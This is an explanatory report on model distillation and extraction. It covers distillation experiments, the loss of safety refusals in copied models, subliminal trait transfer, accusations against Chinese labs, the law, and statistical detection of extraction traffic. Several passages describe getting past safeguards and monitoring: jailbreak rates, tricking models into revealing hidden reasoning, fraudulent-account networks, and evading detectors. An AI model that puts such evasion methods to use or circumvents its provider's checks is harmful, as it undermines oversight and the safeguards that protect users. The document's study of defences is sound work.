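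Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two models with 32 billion parameters. They trained one, a Qwen model, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, without examples of R1's reasoning to copy. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the model distilled from R1, and it also scored lower on every other test they ran. Distillation took less compute as well.

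A reasoning trace contains much more information than a final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the answer alone carries at most 10 bits. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. Guo and colleagues note that solutions written by people often leave out steps that reasoning traces include, such as checking a result.

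Reasoning habits are more like style than like facts, so this is consistent with the 2023 result. A model can use the habit of checking its results on almost any problem, and almost every trace contains an example of it. The smallest distilled model's scores fit this explanation. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics, but only 33.8% on the science questions, which require more knowledge and where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

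### Full traces against summaries

Commercial providers now hide the full trace and show at most a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an experiment on how useful that summary is to a copier. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

OpenAI had an Astra-class model do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It gave both a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks with limits on the number of reasoning tokens.

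| Test and condition | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, limit about 520,000 tokens | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after, limit about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after, limit about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before, limit about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after, limit about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

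With a high token limit, the student trained on full traces won every comparison. With a low one, it lost on ExploitBench, probably because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before finishing.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of abilities. The results support that, but a copier can still learn a lot from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries achieved 73% of the trace-trained student's score on ExploitBench and 80% of its score on SEC-bench Pro. It had started near zero on SEC-bench Pro, so a copier who can do some reinforcement learning may make up much of what the missing traces would have taught.

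日本時事新聞 gives no scores for the starting model, so readers cannot tell how much either student gained from OpenAI's model. The experiment used only one starting model, though OpenAI says it is testing others. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it hides its traces.

### How much the starting model contributes

The R1 distillations show how much depends on the model being trained. All six models got the same 800,000 samples, but their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%. Size explains most of that spread but not all of it. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME, although Llama did better on science questions.

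A copier can also credit the target with ability that the starting model already had. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B got better at financial reasoning. They also trained a version without DeepSeek by giving the model hints about its mistakes and then training it on its own corrected answers. The two versions did equally well in every repetition of the experiment.

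In that case, the target's answers added nothing that the starting model could not have produced itself. The study covers one field and comes from CTGT, a company that promotes its own finance models. Still, it is a good reason not to use the number of answers collected to estimate how much a copier gained. This matters in the dispute over how much particular companies gained from extraction.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

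A chatbot refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to. A copier who wants a good programming model asks the chatbot about programming and keeps the useful answers. The resulting training data contains few or no refusals, so minimising the imitation loss does not teach the copy to refuse.

Some safeguards are also separate programs that check requests and answers, so training on a model's ordinary answers can't reproduce them. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of them on its own and to 4.3% with DeepSeek's external filter switched on.

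Companies often claim, without testing it, that copying a model leaves its safeguards behind. Anthropic offered no measurement to support its February 2026 warning about lost safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says more cautiously that copying can reproduce abilities without necessarily reproducing safety measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that copying lets developers obtain advanced abilities without building safeguards to match. That claim is about whether copiers bother to build safeguards, which they could add later.

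By contrast, in a 2023 experiment on ChatGPT, Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies produced less toxic text than the starting models and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. The training data came from ordinary users, whose requests vary widely, so it presumably included refusals. If so, a copy can learn to refuse as it learns any other behaviour, provided the copier leaves refusals in the data.

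Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested the case where the copier collects only harmless answers. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. Then they sent each model 50 harmful requests. The original Llama model gave unsafe answers to 46%, Meditron to 66% and the copy to 86%.

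The copy was less safe than both models it came from. But Meditron itself failed two thirds of the test, so it had few safeguards to pass on, and the test had only 50 requests, so the gap between Meditron and the copy was just ten answers. The comparison with the original Llama model is more interesting, because training on harmless medical text made Llama much less safe. Part of this drop in safety may be due to greater competence, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow harmful ones better.

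Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied this effect in models that had already learned to refuse. They distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using a public set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Unlike most copiers, they had access to the larger model's probabilities as well as its text. They also fine-tuned the small models on the same dataset without the larger model. The table shows how often each small model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

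| Small model | Before training (%) | Fine-tuned without the larger model (%) | Distilled (%) | Distilled without chat formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Distillation made all three models less safe. Ordinary fine-tuning did just as much damage to Qwen, so the larger model's involvement was not the cause. On another test, SORRY-Bench, the share of harmful requests that Gemma complied with rose from 16% to 53% after fine-tuning alone and to 51% after distillation. Training on harmless material evidently weakens a model's refusals whether or not the material comes from another model.

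Formatting also made a large difference. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show who is speaking. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out during training, the models kept more of their safeguards but improved less at following instructions. The measured loss of safeguards also depended on the test. On AdvBench, which uses blunt harmful requests, all the distilled models still complied less than 6% of the time.

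Other results from 2026 are mixed. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned to reason from its teacher but did not learn the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. Further training to find and repair harmful answers produced a model that was more accurate and less toxic than the baseline. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, toxic output rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, and stereotyped answers more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. In one privacy test, however, leaks of personal information fell from 22.4% to 5.1%.

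Even when developers try to pass on safe behaviour, the student doesn't fully learn it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a gap remains between teacher and student after the student is trained on the teacher's reasoning about safety. A larger or more capable teacher does not reliably make a safer student.

Yu and colleagues measured a different kind of refusal, DeepSeek's political censorship. They wrote pairs of matching questions, one about a topic sensitive in China and one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about core political topics, DeepSeek's answers to the Chinese questions scored 45 points higher than its answers to the matching questions. The model trained on DeepSeek's financial reasoning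 showed a difference of −1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.4 points for the same model before that training.

A bank would be glad if a copied model lost the original's censorship, but the copy could also lose the original's refusals to help with weapons, because the copier trains on questions that never trigger either kind of refusal.

The experiments support the companies' warning when copiers train on harmless, specialised answers and do nothing to restore the safeguards, but they don't show that safeguards always disappear. In the one experiment that copied a leading commercial model, the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the copies learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. A separate risk is that an attacker can use a copy to practise attacks on the target model.

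### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Under certain conditions, a copy can pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its training text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) summarises the 2025 finding. Researchers altered a model's behaviour, had it write text unrelated to the change, and trained a second model on that text. The second model also acquired the altered behaviour, an effect the researchers called *subliminal learning*.

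Suppose a developer trains a model to praise one make of car and then has it write arithmetic exercises. A model trained on those exercises might start to favour the same make, although no exercise mentions cars. Deleting suspicious exercises would not prevent this, because no single exercise contains the preference.

The effect requires both models to have the same base, the pretrained model they started from. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect, did not see it when the bases differed. This requirement rules out the effect in most extraction from commercial models, since the copier usually starts from another company's open model. It is also consistent with the censorship result, because DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have different bases.

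A company that distils its own models is more exposed, because its large and small models may well share a base. A copier is also more exposed if its target is a fine-tuned open model, because the copier might happen to start from the same open model. The copy could then inherit traits of the target that neither the target's developer nor the copier has noticed.

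## Extraction campaigns against commercial models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Google had described a smaller campaign against Gemini eleven days earlier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government made more accusations over the spring and summer. Most of what the public knows about extraction outside research papers comes from disclosures by the targeted companies or by a government that takes their side.

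### One campaign from access to release

MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns, with over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, which let Anthropic follow this campaign further than the other two.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese labs get access through proxy services. These services send some requests through Anthropic's own interface and others through cloud companies that also host Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, the operators replaced it. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, says they did so within hours. Anthropic says the people who set up such accounts most often exploited its offers for educational users, security researchers and start-ups.

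MiniMax's requests concentrated on *agentic* programming, in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Anthropic says all three labs typically sent huge numbers of similar prompts on the few subjects most useful for training a model.

A lab can train its own model on the best of Claude's answers, or it can have Claude write tens of thousands of different exercises and use reinforcement learning to train its model to solve them. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that the companies collecting this data check its quality in case a provider has started to alter its answers.

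Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. The timing of the traffic also matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic observed the data collection and MiniMax's product launch, but it had to infer the training in between because that took place on MiniMax's computers, which Anthropic could not see.

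### What the other campaigns were after

DeepSeek's campaign was small, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but it targeted unusually valuable outputs. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, a use of target models described earlier. It also asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and to write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

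Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It targeted Claude's abilities in programming, data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes an attempt to extract reasoning, with over 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of a summary. The wide range of tasks suggested to Google that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. The report names no company, and it attributes extraction attempts to private firms and researchers around the world, a broader group than the Chinese labs in the other reports.

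The later disclosures involve much larger numbers. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators about a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab Qwen, according to a news story carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic published new figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek, summarised in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Volume | Accounts |
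|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 |
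| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Not given |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for part of the activity | July | 16,000 prompts around the peak | 4,000 users, later 15,000 |

The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the activity looks strange only when the accounts are viewed together.

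The September figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek need care, because they apparently include customer requests that both companies allegedly redirected to Claude. A lab might forward requests because it is short of computing capacity, without training on the answers. Moonshot did run short that summer. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that after the company released its K3 model in July, demand approached the limit of its capacity within 48 hours and it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. The forwarding began in May, however, so the shortage can explain only part of it. 金融界 counts all 23 million exchanges as distillation, although nobody outside the two companies knows how many were used for training.

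OpenAI's case was much smaller, but it involved its models' reasoning, which providers guard more closely than answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, says that the operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it stopped the operation that day. It banned the accounts and fixed the flaw, which it says other companies' models share.

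### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the knowledge of the Chinese government. It gives no evidence that the government knew.

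According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through the providers' own interfaces, cloud hosts, firms that bundle many models behind one interface, and the grey-market transfer stations. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saved money. If a provider blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another. CyberInsider adds that the companies automatically stripped identifying information from requests.

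The agencies also say what each company wanted:

- DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal work, creative and professional writing, and data for fine-tuning.
- Moonshot sought software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning.
- Alibaba sought software engineering, customer-service dialogue and the creation of images and characters.
- MiniMax sought reasoning traces and software engineering.
- StepFun sought programming and agentic skills.
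- Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026, according to CyberInsider.

The agencies also describe activity other than distillation. They say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development and tried to trick the agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, for which Moonshot needed no fake account because OpenAI published the weights under a licence that lets anyone build on the model.

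Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the advisory's detail about each company unusually specific. Some of that detail cannot be right. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Ten of the twelve models appear below with their release dates.

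| US model | Released | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
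| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

So eight of the twelve models came out too late to help train the original R1, and at least three came out after the period that the advisory gives. Later US models could have contributed to DeepSeek's updates, which included a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December. But that would mean the period is wrong, and the advisory itself describes R1 as a model from early 2025. Similarly, the MiniMax entry includes Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, among the sources for M2, which MiniMax had released in October.

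DeepSeek may still have queried US models. Perhaps the agencies had a list of every model that DeepSeek had queried over a longer period and attached it to the two model names that readers would recognise. If so, the advisory is poor evidence for its main claim, which depends on which answers were used to train which model.

The agencies' main claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies put into collecting answers but not how much the answers improved their models.

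The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model.

### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic says it identified the three labs in its February report with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, features of the infrastructure, and *metadata*, the information that accompanies a request apart from the prompt text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

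These kinds of evidence vary in strength. In the DeepSeek case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. This is good evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, but it doesn't show who that was, and a reseller's accounts would look much the same. The link to DeepSeek comes from metadata, which Anthropic says it traced to specific researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

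A match with named employees is much stronger evidence than a match in timing. Many ordinary customers switch quickly when a better model comes out, as MiniMax did with the new Claude model. Even a match with an employee does not prove extraction, because an engineer who secretly uses Claude to write code is breaking Anthropic's rules but not necessarily extracting anything. Extraction has to be judged from the content of the prompts, and thousands of requests to grade answers against a rubric do look like the work of a lab training a model.

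Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake, but its post describes kinds of evidence and contains no logs, addresses or metadata. Withholding these is sensible, since the operators could use them to learn which traces to remove. OpenAI disclosed even less. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity and that it was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and cited security reasons when asked.

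When several accusers name the same companies, that adds some confidence, but less than it seems to. Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, so a later accusation may partly rest on the same evidence. OpenAI separately told the US House of Representatives' select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, and Just Security treats this statement as corroboration.

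This evidence makes it likely that people at the three labs queried Claude in bulk. The exact counts are less certain, because the proxy services mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic has not explained how it separated them.

### How the accused companies answered

Moonshot has argued back in public. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused it of stealing US technology to make Kimi K3. US officials said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, among other models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the reply of a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian. Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Xian wrote, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, which would be a world record. (李 dates K3's release to 17 July.)

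Two weeks is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like K3 from scratch, but long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one. The MiniMax episode suggests that a lab with accounts and scripts in place can start collecting from a new model within a day. Even so, Moonshot would have had to collect the answers, clean them, train on them and test the result before the launch. Xian's argument makes it doubtful that Fable 5 contributed much to K3, but it doesn't address whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models. The campaign against OpenAI surged in the last week of July, so the material collected then can only have helped a later model.

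The day before Kratsios's accusation, 黄震昕 (Huang Zhenxin), who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy. 李 reports that Huang credited K3's performance to original work on its design. A new method of adjusting parameters during training supposedly gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. Other techniques help the model handle very long tasks and pass information between its layers.

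Even if these improvements are real, Moonshot could have trained on Claude's answers, because a better design makes training more efficient whatever text the lab uses. Huang rejected the charge that K3 replicates an existing model, which is narrower than the charge that Moonshot used another company's outputs.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's letter, according to Euronext.

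### How much the copied answers mattered

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open language models, has argued that public research shows only a small effect from this kind of distillation. The CTGT study of financial reasoning, in which DeepSeek's answers added nothing, supports that. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the complaining companies, attacked K3 for undercutting the companies that pay for frontier research. But according to 李, he acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

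DeepSeek's distillations of R1 suggest the opposite, and they needed only 800,000 samples. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first complaint about DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, but MiniMax's 13 million are more than enough by that standard.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare the extracted answers with a model's pretraining data or its fine-tuning data. Ten billion tokens of extracted text would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reports pretraining V3. Fine-tuning uses far less text, so the same ten billion tokens could make up most of it. Since facts come mostly from pretraining and reasoning habits can come from fine-tuning, extraction could contribute heavily to a Chinese model's reasoning while adding little to its factual knowledge. A lab could settle the question by training the same large model with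 and without the extracted answers, but the only labs that have those answers either deny using them or do not discuss it.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation matters more than the current size of its effect suggests. It says that China keeps the gain each time its developers distil a new generation of US models, and that this is happening just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The argument is reasonable if distillation gives a substantial head start, but that is disputed.

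Critics also suspect the accusers' motives. Shen quotes AI experts who called the charges against Moonshot "political" and "reckless". Critics also complain that Anthropic times its disclosures to support export controls on advanced chips. The June letter went to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, shortly before a hearing on AI. The February post argued for the controls. It said that much of the Chinese labs' quick progress comes from extraction, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. It added that large-scale extraction also needs restricted chips.

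Anthropic can answer that it has always openly supported these controls. It also had a reason to keep quiet about extraction, because investors may pay less for a company whose product rivals can copy cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026) connects the Alibaba dispute to this concern about Anthropic's stock-market listing. An announcement can still be true if a company times it to suit its politics.

The argument about chips is weaker. In DeepSeek's comparison, distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning. If that holds for extraction from Claude, chip controls slow extraction less than they slow independent research, and tightening them would make extraction more attractive.

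A third objection is that the complainants built their own models from other people's work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI trained on enormous amounts of text whose authors had not agreed to it, and writers and publishers have sued over this. It seems odd for these companies to object when others train on their output. In their defence, reading a public web page does not require thousands of accounts in false names, and books have no safeguards that copying could remove. But many websites also forbid automated collection in their terms, which makes the difference smaller. The objection is about fairness and gives no reason to doubt that the campaigns took place.

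### The law on copying a model's answers

US officials describe extraction as theft. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged campaign a "heist" of American intellectual property. Providers have several possible claims under US law, but each has a gap.

**Breach of contract** is the simplest claim. The providers' terms forbid training competing models on their outputs, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that extraction from Gemini can lead to legal action. But a contract binds the party that accepted it. When a lab buys access through a transfer station, a reseller accepts the terms, probably under a false name, and the lab may say that it never agreed to them. A provider that wins in a US court would still have to collect from a company in China.

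**Copyright** protects a model's answers weakly or not at all, as the experts in Shen's article point out. In the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that a computer system had made by itself. A customer who heavily shapes an answer might own some rights in it, but the provider would not benefit. Copyright also protects the expression of ideas but not methods or skills, and a copier wants the model's skills. The provider owns its software's code, but extraction does not copy that code.

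**Trade secret law** fits better, at least for hidden reasoning. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Act allows reverse engineering, so a competitor may buy a product and work out how it was made, but it forbids acquiring a secret through misrepresentation. Opening accounts under false names arguably counts as misrepresentation.

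A provider cannot easily claim that an answer is secret after sending it to a paying customer, but the precedent of *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) might help. The defendants had used a program to take millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a single one. The appeals court held that public access to each quote did not by itself defeat the trade secret claim, because collecting more than any human could might still be improper. An encrypted reasoning trace is easier to claim as a secret, since the provider has plainly tried to keep it from the customer. OpenAI therefore seems to have a stronger trade secret claim over the July campaign than Anthropic has over most of the exchanges it reported in February.

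Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at the end of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov. The White House had addressed the subject on 23 April in a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memorandum accuses mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from US models. A memorandum can direct the agencies' work, but it does not make distillation illegal. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs.

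## Detecting extraction in accounts and requests

A provider has little legal recourse against a lab in China, so it has to find extraction in its own traffic and cut it off. This is difficult because an extractor's request usually looks like anyone else's. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen repeatedly, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send that once, so only the repetition across many accounts made it suspicious.

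### Why one request is not enough

Extractors often take their queries from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia sentences, reading-comprehension exercises or medical questions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested whether existing methods for spotting unusual text could detect such queries one at a time. They measured how often each method rated a random extraction query as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%. The DATE method scored 49.5%, and a method that measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal queries (its *Mahalanobis distance*) scored 70.1%.

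Many requests together are more informative than one. Suppose one in ten honest requests is a programming exercise, compared with one in five of an extractor's. A single programming exercise is then almost no evidence of extraction. But 1,500 honest requests would typically include about 150 exercises, give or take a dozen, so an account with 300 in 1,500 stands out.

### PRADA and SEAT

The first detectors of this kind protected image classifiers. PRADA, from 2019, compares each new query from an account with the account's earlier queries in the same category and records the distance to the nearest one. For an honest user, these distances tend to form a bell curve. Copiers at the time often made artificial images by changing existing ones in regular steps, which makes the distances bunch around a few values. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances depart too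 far from a bell curve.

SEAT, from 2021, looks for clusters of similar queries. It uses an *encoder*, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for altered versions of the same image. SEAT counts the pairs of similar images in each account's queries and flags the account when the count exceeds a limit. A copier who starts with a few images and makes thousands of variations will soon exceed the limit.

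Neither method works on language models without changes. Liu, Guo and Dong found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers. Someone copying a language model can use real text, so they don't need thousands of slightly altered questions.

Both detection methods improved when the researchers adapted them to compare whole batches of text queries and to flag unusually high or low values. An extractor's questions can be more alike or more spread out than normal questions, depending on how the extractor chose them.

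### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector compares a batch of recent queries, called a *window*, with the provider's past traffic. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. An encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, a standard statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same source:

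$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the encoded queries in the new window and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are those in a sample of normal traffic. The function $k$ measures how similar two queries are, from 1 if they are identical down to almost 0 if they are very different. The formula adds the average similarity within the new window to the average similarity within normal traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

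For example, suppose pairs of normal queries have an average similarity of 0.3. If the new window is also normal, all three averages are about 0.3 and the score is about 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If an extractor wrote the whole window, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.6 with each other and 0.25 with normal ones. The score is then 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Honest traffic dilutes this signal quickly. If a fraction $\rho$ of the window comes from the extractor and the rest is honest, the expected score is $\rho^2$ times the score for a pure attack. When $\rho$ is 5%, the signal is 400 times weaker, so the 0.4 in the example becomes 0.001. The detector needs a large window to distinguish such a small number from chance.

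The researchers set the alarm threshold without examples of extraction. They compared samples of normal traffic with each other and chose the score that 95% of these comparisons stayed below. They compared each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 samples of normal traffic and averaged the 20 scores.

They tested 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal queries. The extraction queries came from four published methods, including Model Leeching and QEDKS. The table shows the percentage of windows that set off an alarm, with results for three of the adapted older methods.

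| Detector | Honest windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | Extraction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The false-alarm rate was much lower than the 5% one might expect from the threshold, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set it.

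The detector worked much better with larger windows. On five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% extraction when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

An extractor who knows about the detector can choose questions that look more normal. Liu, Guo and Dong simulated this with a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the evasion reduced detection at 5% extraction from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. At 10% extraction or more, the detector still caught every window. They note that a more determined attacker might do better, for instance by paraphrasing the questions.

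The detector also depends on clean records of normal traffic. When extraction queries made up 5% of those records, 62.7% of honest windows set off alarms, while only 0.3% of windows with 5% extraction did, because the windows with extraction matched the contaminated records and the honest ones did not. A provider that failed to notice extractors for months may have this problem. Contamination of 1% did much less damage, leaving false alarms at 1.1% and roughly halving the detection rate for windows with 5% extraction.

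The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is probably too optimistic for individual accounts, because the researchers built each honest window by drawing queries at random from the same collection as the normal traffic. A real customer's requests are not a random sample of everyone's. Requests from a law firm that summarises contracts all day may differ from average traffic as much as an extractor's do, and MMD measures only the size of that difference.

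### What accounts reveal

A provider can check its suspicions against evidence that has nothing to do with the text. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. Each of the main signals can also have an innocent explanation:

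| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share a payment method | One operator controls them | An employer pays for its staff |
| Accounts send similar requests at coordinated times | A program divides one job among them | Customers run the same software on a schedule |
| A new account uses its full allowance from the first day | It replaces a banned account | A start-up has just launched a product |
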